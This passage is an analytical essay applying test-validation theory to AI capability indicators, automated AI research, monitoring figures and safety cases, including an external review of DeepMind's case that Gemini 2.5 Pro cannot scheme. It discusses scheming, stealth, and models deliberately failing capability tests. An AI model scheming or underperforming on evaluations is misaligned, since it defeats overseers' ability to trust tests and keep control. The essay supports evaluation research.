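Here t is the threshold, and the four costs are those of a needless response (FP), a missed event (FN), a response to a real event (TP) and correctly doing nothing (TN). In the article's example, the costs are 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected and treated one, 5 for a needless intervention and 0 for correctly doing nothing, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6 percent. In the invented illustration, if the response prevented only half the harm, the cost of responding to a real event would be 10, and the threshold would rise from 1/21 to 1/11. If it prevented none, the threshold would be 100 percent, so even a perfect indicator would give no reason to respond.

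The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 5 percent chance happen about 5 percent of the time. Nobody can check this for an event that has never happened. The costs can therefore show how convincing a warning needs to be, but the probability and the likelihood ratio have to come from an argument.

Cronbach and Meehl's rule that users should treat an unproven test's scores only as suggestions puts the burden of proof on the test. Cizek similarly calls it "professionally reckless" to use scores whose meaning is unsupported or unclear. This is good advice about what to believe and about most uses of tests, but it is too strict as a rule for every decision because it leaves out the harm that waiting can do. In the illustration, it is right to take the minor precaution if the event is at least 5 percent likely, even for someone who doesn't accept that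 a high reading means danger. Following up a suggestion is also a minor response, so in many cases the rule and the calculation will lead to the same action.

When the stakes are very high, someone who wants an indicator to influence a decision still has to show that its readings should change the probability of the event by enough to affect that decision. If missing the event would do 20,000 times as much harm as responding, a response is worthwhile when the event's probability is above about .005 percent. If people think the event is more likely than that before they look at any indicator, the response is worthwhile anyway, and a high reading doesn't change the decision.

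### Objections to validation by argument

A test's developers often write the argument for it themselves, and they have obvious reasons to find the argument convincing. Kane deals with this by dividing validation into two stages. In the formative stage, the developers clarify the argument, improve the test and make a preliminary case. In the summative stage, investigators try to refute the argument by testing its most doubtful assumptions. Kane compares this to Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation, and adds that outside critics are particularly good at finding hidden assumptions.

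That is a good description of what should happen, but the method doesn't ensure that anyone besides the developer will criticize the argument. A developer could write the argument, choose which assumptions to call doubtful, test those and declare the result satisfactory. An independent evaluator would need enough access to the test and its data to challenge assumptions the developer didn't choose.

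Others complain that "plausible" is too loose a standard. Kane says that investigators can sometimes strengthen a case by changing the interpretive argument to fit the data. For example, if the algebra test turned out to be useless for placing students in science courses, the college could drop that use and keep the rest. Narrowing a claim this way is honest, but a developer could use the same freedom to explain away every failure. To guard against this, Kane requires developers to state claims clearly enough for others to evaluate and to put a substantially revised argument through the process again. Cronbach and Meehl's demand for fresh data also seems necessary.

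Kane accepts that the final verdict is a judgment of degree. He quotes Ernest House's view that an evaluation "persuades rather than convinces, argues rather than demonstrates". Users therefore have no clear standard for how much persuasion is enough. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* says that, despite Kane's efforts, it is still unclear how much evidence, and what kind, a claim to validity requires. *The interpretation-use argument* reports Schilling's criticism that the approach is too flexible to be practical, but defends the flexibility because medical educators use so many kinds of assessment. When an argument ends in a decision, part of the standard comes from how bad each possible mistake would be, because that determines how probable the event has to be to justify acting.

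Researchers can also easily fill in the framework without evaluating any evidence. Hawkins and colleagues found 57 pieces of evidence about a questionnaire on health literacy, which is people's ability to find, understand and use health information, and sorted them under the five inferences. They state that they did not assess how good the evidence was. A reader might mistake such a table for a completed validity argument, even though one inference could have twenty weak studies behind it and another a single strong one.

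Another objection is that validity becomes too broad a concept, because an argument that includes decisions also includes costs, fairness and politics, which have little to do with measurement. On Borsboom's causal account, most of these considerations are irrelevant to whether a test is valid. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single integrated judgment of meaning and use that the prevailing definition seems to require.

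Kane replies, in a passage Cizek quotes, that testing organisations chose to put both under "validity". They could move some of this to another heading, but would then have to rewrite much of their standard advice to test developers. Cizek answers that they should, just as astronomers had to revise their textbooks after Copernicus. Kane could also point out that an argument need only be as long as the claim requires. The argument for the Test of English as a Foreign Language filled a book, but a teacher who gives a spelling quiz to find out which of twenty words a class should practise again needs only a few sentences.

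## Interpretive arguments for two AI indicators

A warning about automated AI research needs a much longer argument than a spelling quiz does, because it begins with test results and ends with an event nobody has seen. The argument might run as follows:

| Step | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | The readings are accurate: AI systems did finish these tasks and lead this share of the work |
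| Generalization | They would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind |
| Extrapolation | They would do about as well in real research, including the parts that are hard to score |
| Explanation | The readings are rising because research capacity is rising |
| Acceleration | More research capacity speeds up AI development, and the speed-up feeds itself until people can no longer supervise it |
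| Decision | Companies should respond in a stated way |

Five of these are Kane's inferences. The step to acceleration is an addition, and it goes beyond measurement.

### The readings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

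As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes an expert, and then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simplified form, this is much the same equation that Desai and colleagues used for ability and difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 0.7 (an invented value), the model has an 80 percent chance of success only on tasks of about 7 hours or less. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably replace a person for 27 hours.

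Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, chat messages and documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. No work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

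A third reading, for general capability, comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

### Are the readings accurate?

The scoring behind METR's time horizons is well supported because a program can check most of the answers. A model may still pass the check by taking a shortcut, but evaluators can look for shortcuts in the transcripts.

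Anthropic's ratings are harder to trust because Claude both described the work and rated it. The strongest rival interpretation is that the raters credited Claude with leading work that people had directed. Two models from one family could easily share that error, so agreement between them would not reveal it.

Model raters can also miss rare categories. In Reynolds's (2026) *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, a language model graded 54 outputs, including 18 of its own, and was given the expected behaviour for each task. It matched Reynolds's labels 67 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the type of label, but matched none of the "risky" or "partly successful" labels. This was a small pilot with one person's provisional labels. Still, if Anthropic's raters missed AI-led work while it was rare, the February figure is too low and the growth since then looks steeper than it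 was.

The size of the jump from 1 to 26 percent also depends on where the cutoff is. Suppose that task autonomy follows a normal distribution and that the whole distribution moved up between February and August. To raise the share above a fixed cutoff from 1 to 26 percent, it must have moved by about 1.7 standard deviations, which is a large change. The same change would raise the share above a lower cutoff from 50 to about 95 percent, so the reported increase would be nearly twofold instead of 26-fold.

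This step holds well for the time horizons. Anthropic's index gives a credible direction but not a credible exact share. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, and these evaluators could fix much of this problem by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

### Would other tasks give the same result?

The human times are the main weakness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the task set that METR used before November, in which it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other times. Timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars.

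The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, though, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

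ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, they would finish sooner than others would have, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and AI progress would look slower than it is.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI systems either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters more for interpreting the early part of METR's graph than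 the recent part.

The trend has also been reasonably predictable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster describes an earlier median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 60 percent chance of between roughly 15 and 40 hours. The forecaster soon decided this was too low, because an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came only months into the year. The 27 hours that METR reported in November fall inside the original range, although METR measured them on different tasks. This is real predictive evidence, but the forecaster predicted the indicator rather than the event it is supposed to warn of.

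Generalization therefore has good support for the trend and only rough support for any particular number of hours.

### From test tasks to research

The evidence here is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic do actual research on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

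Each of those failures had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try another. Much research has no such score. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

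The test has only 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times out of 100, so even the August result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results don't establish that newer models are worse. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between these results and the human score of 77 percent. The criterion is also imperfect, because people reach only 77 percent and so the "right" answers are partly a matter of taste, as the test's name indicates.

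According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and her colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

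Models also do worse at ordinary work than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the difference. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can complete inside the companies. Naam compares these figures with time horizons converted from scores on the capability index. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, though an error in the conversion would change these ratios. If the ratios are right, the factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of growth at 3.6 months per doubling.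 If horizons in real work were growing as fast as horizons on benchmarks, the benchmarks would be a year and a half ahead, and the warning would be early but sound. Naam argues that the gap is widening, at least at OpenAI between June and October. That would be much more damaging, because we could not use the benchmark trend to predict when real work will catch up.

The extrapolation is sound for research problems that come with a score. Little evidence yet supports extending it to choosing which problems to work on or judging whether an idea is good.

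### What the rising readings reflect

Time horizons, Anthropic's index and the Epoch index have all risen together. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rose over the same months and probably all depend on general capability. Controlling for general capability might leave very little correlation between them.

If AI systems are getting better at research because they are getting better at everything, this particular warning may still hold. A more troubling explanation for rising scores is that developers have trained their systems hard on tasks that a program can check, so scores on those tasks rise faster than research capacity does.

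Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some evidence for this. Epoch found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gave models no external tools, a setup that recent training had not emphasised. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a change.

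If research capacity is rising generally, results on new kinds of problems and on problems without a score should improve some time after results on checkable problems do. If targeted training is responsible, they should keep falling further behind. The results on judgment so far fit the targeted-training explanation somewhat better, but they come from few tests, and nobody has repeated those tests for long enough to show a trend.

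### From research ability to acceleration

Until recently, no observations supported this step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some, drawn from internal data and staff interviews. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

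The interval covers very different situations. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, then AI alone has made research about 1.5 times as fast. At the bottom of the interval, the same share means AI alone has made research only about 1.15 times as fast.

The data could also reflect a single jump produced by Anthropic's larger Mythos models. METR argues against a jump alone, but *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits METR's graph quite well. A commenter on *gw's Shortform* (2026) makes a similar point about a later METR report on OpenAI. OpenAI had failed to scale up one stage of training for two years, so its recent gains could be two years of ordinary human research arriving at once, which would look like acceleration on a graph but would not continue.

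The scale is a further difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Suppose an index rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. If each point in the second year stands for half as much research ability as a point in the first, ability grew by the same amount in both years. Relabelling the scale can therefore create or remove an acceleration, though it cannot change which model is better.

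Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The available evidence does not meet Cronbach and Meehl's requirement that the steps of inference be public. METR's judgment deserves some weight, since METR saw the data and has no obvious reason to please Anthropic, but relying on it means trusting METR, because others cannot check the argument.

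Even a confirmed doubling would fall short of the event itself, in which the speed-up sustains itself and outruns supervision. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the self-sustaining part into a loop: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Each stage can be written as an exponent. If ability A grows with accumulated effort S, labour L grows with ability, and current effort R grows with labour while the number of chips stays fixed, then

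$$A = S^{c},\qquad L = A^{a},\qquad R = L^{b} = S^{abc}$$

Effort adds to S, so S grows at a rate equal to S raised to the power abc. Each doubling of ability takes less time than the last if the product abc is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. With the invented values a = 2, c = 1.2 and b = .5, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If b is .4 instead, because experiments have to wait for chips, the product is .96 and progress gradually slows. This small change in b, which no benchmark measures, reverses the conclusion.

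Davidson thinks that METR's findings make the stage from better models to more labour look much stronger, but that they are weaker evidence about b. A doubling of speed without a shortage of chips rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion after it.

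Judgment could also be a bottleneck. If AI systems instantly did the 80 percent of research that is checkable and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be five times as fast. More progress on checkable tasks would not make it any faster. That would require the abilities that TASTE and METR's open-ended tasks showed to be lacking.

The loss of supervision is the least documented part. IT之家 gives some of Anthropic's oversight figures. In August, a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers read the 50 or so with the highest priority. If the number of transcripts doubled and the reviewers still read 50, the share they read would halve. But these figures don't include the number of harmful actions that both monitors missed, which is needed to judge whether supervision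 is keeping up.

This is the weakest step in the argument. It rests on a plausible mechanism, one estimated speed-up whose cause is contested, and guesses about exponents that nobody has measured. This is enough to take the possibility seriously, but far too little to conclude from a given time horizon that the event is near.

### Waiting before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation for leading AI companies. It would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

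A short wait doesn't need the whole argument to be true. Say that a wait costs 1 whether or not it turns out to have been necessary, that losing supervision of AI development would cost 1,000, and that p is the probability that this is about to happen. If q is the chance that people find and fix the problem during the wait, waiting is worthwhile when

$$1000\,pq > 1$$

If q is 10 percent, p has to be above 1 percent, and if q is 1 percent, p has to be above 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and a cost of 1,000 is arguably far too low. On these figures, someone who finds the acceleration step quite doubtful could still favour the wait, but only if someone would learn something during the 90 days. The case for the proposal therefore depends at least as much on what evaluators would do with the time as on any indicator.

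An indicator would still need a rule for when a model counts as "much stronger". Vague wording invites disputes. For example, Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold called "dramatic acceleration", and Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A numerical rule would be clearer. Time horizons suit such a rule better than their wide error ranges suggest, because an error in the human completion times affects the old and new models' horizons in much the same way and mostly cancels when the two are compared.

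A numerical rule would also change how companies behave. If a gain of five points on the Epoch index triggered a wait, a company could build a series of models four points apart and never wait. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each gain from the last model that completed a wait. They would also need to test unreleased models that companies use internally, because those models would help build the next ones.

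So the indicator gives reasonable support to a temporary and fairly cheap precaution, on condition that somebody uses the time well.

### Safety cases

After a wait, a company would have to justify going ahead. In aviation and nuclear power, this is usually done with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It contains claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them, which serve the same function as Toulmin's warrants. A consideration that would invalidate a step in the argument is called a defeater.

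An interpretive argument starts from a score and sets out what can be concluded from it, while a safety case starts from the conclusion, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Both produce much the same chain from evidence to conclusion, with much the same weak points. Lee and colleagues note that engineers who write safety cases for aircraft can usually rely on precise specifications and known failure modes. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and often have no settled right answer to test it against.

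The burden of proof is different, however. A warning can justify a cheap precaution even if it is probably wrong, whereas a safety case has to be very probably right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each:

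$$.993^7 \approx .95$$

They doubted that anyone could reach 99.3 percent on claims that involve predictions about the future. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could help, because the claim would still have support if one of them failed.

### A review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were, because it lacked the necessary abilities.

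*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by six outside reviewers. Each worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

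The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. They then checked its scope, and two of them each examined the logic of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also drew its own model of the system, worked out its own routes to harm, and built counter-cases against the parts the argument most depended on. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counterbalance developers who hope to show the opposite. This is close to what Kane wanted from the summative stage of validation.

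The reviewers' first finding was that the main claim was broader than the evidence. It stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming when the company uses the model internally. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They proposed that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other kinds of harm it covers.

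The reviewers pointed to two accidents to show that severe harm doesn't require secrecy. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. These examples count against the broad claim that severe harm requires secrecy, and against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They are weaker evidence about scheming, since nobody in either case was trying to do damage, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

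The next defeater concerns an "or". DeepMind's argument used two abilities: stealth (S), and situational awareness (A), which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is operating in. Its structure was

$$\text{harm} \Rightarrow (S \wedge A),\qquad \neg S \vee \neg A,\qquad \text{therefore } \neg\,\text{harm}$$

In words, severe harm needs both abilities, the model lacks one or the other, and so it cannot cause severe harm. The logic is valid. The reviewers attacked the first premise, because they thought that a model with only one of the abilities might still do severe harm. For instance, a model with poor situational awareness might not need it if its users supply the relevant information. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both:

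$$\text{harm} \Rightarrow (S \vee A),\qquad \neg S \wedge \neg A,\qquad \text{therefore } \neg\,\text{harm}$$

The change to "and" makes the claim harder to support. Suppose DeepMind is 90 percent sure that the model lacks stealth and 90 percent sure that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two judgments are independent. The chance that the model lacks at least one is 99 percent, but the chance that it lacks both is only 81 percent, so the claim's chance of being wrong rises from 1 percent to 19 percent. The reviewers also described accidents that need neither ability, so the change repairs the argument only if DeepMind also narrows its main claim.

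The reviewers also objected to the thresholds. DeepMind held that a dangerous model would need stealth at the level of the best humans and at least "basic" situational awareness. The reviewers read the sources cited for the second threshold and found that they support only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Nothing tied either threshold to a specific way harm could occur. The reviewers proposed describing the whole system as the company would use it, including its tools, its memory and the people who check its work, and deriving the thresholds from realistic threats to that system. Their own description of the system had eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested only the language model.

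Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on a single task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did not show the tested behaviour, but only weak evidence that it lacked the ability in actual use. In Kane's terms, the argument lost support at the extrapolation step, as it did for automated research. The reviewers recommended a wider range of tests, run on the complete system.

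Low scores are also harder to interpret than high ones. A model that solves a 27-hour research task without having seen the answer can do such tasks, but a model that fails a test of stealth may be unable to pass it or may have failed deliberately. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility of deliberate failure, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

It was also unclear how long the case would last. DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. In 2026, time horizons can double in that time, and the reviewers pointed out that developers are trying to improve several of the abilities the case relies on the model lacking, such as planning. They asked for a list of observations that would invalidate the case, such as a sudden gain in capability or a change in how the company uses the model.

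The review has limits. The reviewers held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it as research. Some had never worked on a safety case before. They also tried to grade the evidence by how much more likely it would be if each claim were true than if it were false, but they did not publish numbers because the judgments were too subjective. The two people who did the grading found the exercise a useful discipline but did not find the results directly useful.

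DeepMind had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters in the reviewers' list, including the small number of people in its human comparison groups and the chance that companies will supervise AI systems less closely than employees. It published these ten alongside the case, which helped the reviewers considerably. But it did not estimate the remaining risk from these defeaters or explain why that risk was acceptable, and the reviewers concluded that until someone does, nobody can say how much confidence the case deserves.

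## How far coherence can replace prediction

The warning about automated research and DeepMind's safety case both rest on measures that nobody has been able to check against a catastrophe. Their defenders can appeal to coherence instead, which is the fit of an indicator's readings with related measures and with accepted theory. Written out in steps, the argument for a warning runs like this:

1. The measures that agree with the indicator are independent enough that a shared error is unlikely to explain the agreement.
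2. The network of predictions around the indicator could have failed, and it did not.
3. Therefore the indicator measures the construct.
4. The construct leads to the event.
5. Therefore a rising indicator is evidence that the event is nearer.

Unlike the claim that the construct leads to the event, independence and the possibility of failure are matters of measurement, and investigators can collect data on both.

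### How scientists came to trust thermometers

The thermometer is the best precedent for relying on coherence, because nobody had a prior standard of temperature to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl use it to illustrate what they call the "bootstraps" effect. People could already feel that some objects were hotter than others, and they found that the length of a column of mercury correlated with how hot things felt. Different observers also agreed on the length. Using the mercury made other regularities clearer. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later developed kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of unseen particles and accounts for the mercury's expansion. By then the thermometer was a better guide to temperature than the sense of touch that had first supported it.

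The philosopher Hasok Chang tells a more difficult version of this history in *Inventing Temperature*. As Granados Mateo (2026) explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, choosing a thermometer seemed circular. To infer temperature from the length of a column of liquid, an investigator needs to know how the liquid expands with temperature, but finding that out requires a thermometer the investigator already trusts.

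Thermometers filled with different liquids can give very different readings, even if they all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book, reports that when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test of which liquid makes the most accurate thermometer. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the mixture's temperature, and compared the result with the thermometer readings. Mercury came closest, reading 38.6 where the calculated temperature was 40, compared with 33.7 for alcohol and 19.2 for water. But the calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected that nobody had established this, so De Luc's test depended on a theory about as doubtful as the thermometers.

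In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault applied a more modest test, checking only whether thermometers of one kind agreed with one another when details of their construction varied. Mercury thermometers did not agree. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another, made with a different glass, read 354.0. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. The test needed hardly any theory of heat. It mainly assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers that give different readings for it cannot both be right.

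This is a far stricter test than the convergent evidence that psychologists collect. Between 100 and 350 degrees, the readings of those two mercury thermometers correlate above .999, because both rise in almost a straight line. A psychologist would consider that perfect agreement, but Regnault saw a difference of 6.5 degrees and decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees. Two AI benchmarks can't be compared in this way because they have no common unit, so a system can score 70 on one and 40 on the other without either being wrong.

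Regnault still had not proved that air thermometers were correct, since air might expand unevenly in the same way at every density. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by up to 2.95 degrees. If several kinds of thermometer had passed his test but disagreed with each other, the test could not have shown which was correct.

Chang answers the circularity with what he calls epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard that they cannot fully justify, and use it to make discoveries that later let them correct it. Henry Cavendish, for instance, had to assume that mercury contracts regularly until it freezes in order to find its freezing point. Claude Pouillet later measured the same temperature with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made of bismuth and copper. All of them gave a freezing point of about −40 degrees.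 Each instrument was open to doubt, but they worked in such different ways that a shared error was unlikely.

### What thermometers had in their favour

Regnault could heat a bath to the same temperature as often as he liked. He could also change the type of glass, the density of the air or the gas while keeping everything else the same. He was testing for exact agreement, so a difference of 2 percent counted against mercury thermometers. A psychological theory that predicts only a positive correlation is much easier to confirm, particularly where most variables correlate anyway (the "crud factor").

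AI evaluations share the first two advantages. An evaluator can run a system on the same tasks a hundred times, train otherwise similar systems with different amounts of computation, and plant a property to see whether a detector finds it. Measures of how companies work have neither advantage, because there are few leading companies and no company's year can be repeated. Both kinds of measure lack exact laws. For example, no theory predicts how much research capacity a system should gain from twice the computation, so evaluators have no precise value to check their results against.

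The precedent therefore gives some reason to expect that investigators can learn to measure AI capabilities well, even without starting from an agreed standard, but much less reason to expect that they can predict an unprecedented event, as one of De Luc's other experiments illustrates.

To find out how water behaves without dissolved air, De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of it to expel the air. When he then heated the water at normal atmospheric pressure, it reached 112.2 degrees without boiling, and then boiled explosively. The thermometer had measured the temperature correctly, but the rule that water boils at 100 degrees failed because it depended on dissolved air, which ordinary water had always contained. Someone using the thermometer to warn of boiling would have expected it 12 degrees too early and expected it to be much gentler.

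De Luc boiled water under unusual conditions and found that its boiling point depended on a previously unnoticed factor. If the rule that connects AI research capacity to a loss of supervision also depends on an unnoticed factor, measuring research capacity more accurately won't reveal it.

### What agreement is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the independence of the measures matters. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's AI systems can do research without people, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three signs then appear: a high score on a research evaluation, a fall in the hours that staff log on experiments, and a rise in the share of spending that goes to equipment. Each sign is four times as likely if the systems have the capacity as it is if they don't. If the signs are independent, apart from their common relation to the capacity, the investigator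 multiplies the odds by four for each:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 4\times 4\times 4=\frac{64}{9}$$

Odds of 64 to 9 equal a probability of 88 percent. If the signs are wholly dependent, for example because all three come from one optimistic estimate by the company's managers, the investigator has in effect seen only one sign, and the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters that a prediction could have failed. Suppose each of the three signs appears in 80 percent of cases with the capacity and 20 percent of cases without it. A missing sign then divides the odds by four, which cancels the effect of one that appears. If the investigator would have counted almost anything as a success, so that each sign appears in 95 percent of cases with the capacity and 90 percent without it, even three successes barely raise the odds.

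| Evidence | Probability of the capacity, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| Three independent signs | 88% |
| Three partly dependent signs (the second and third only double the odds) | 64% |
| Three wholly dependent signs | 31% |
| Two independent signs, with the third absent | 31% |
| Three independent signs that would probably have appeared anyway | 12% |

Most sets of AI measures probably belong somewhere in the middle of this table. Benchmark scores are partly dependent on one another because of shared formats, training data and general capability, so another benchmark adds less evidence than an independent measure would. Logged hours and spending come from different records, so they could add more than another benchmark, provided that the same managers don't prepare both.

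### Coherent stories that are false

A well-written novel is coherent but usually not true, as Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* Philosophers have long debated this problem in connection with coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs. Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, describes two traditional objections: fit among beliefs does not by itself connect them with the world, and for any coherent set of beliefs there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it.

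Coherentists often answer with the example of witnesses. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. So many false stories are possible that the witnesses would be unlikely to hit on the same one by chance, so their agreement can make the story very probable even if no single witness deserves much trust. Lewis thought each witness must deserve at least a little trust to begin with, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence alone was enough.

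Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. A witness who deserves no trust is equally likely to tell a story whether it is true or false, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. Agreement can therefore strengthen existing support but cannot create it. Olsson adds that a little influence between witnesses weakens this effect without eliminating it.

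Some measures in a network need support beyond their agreement with the others. The first thermometers could be checked against the sense of touch, which is crude but does respond to heat. A research evaluation could be checked against trials that record how much time AI systems save researchers. If the benchmarks in a set are supported only by one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are valid.

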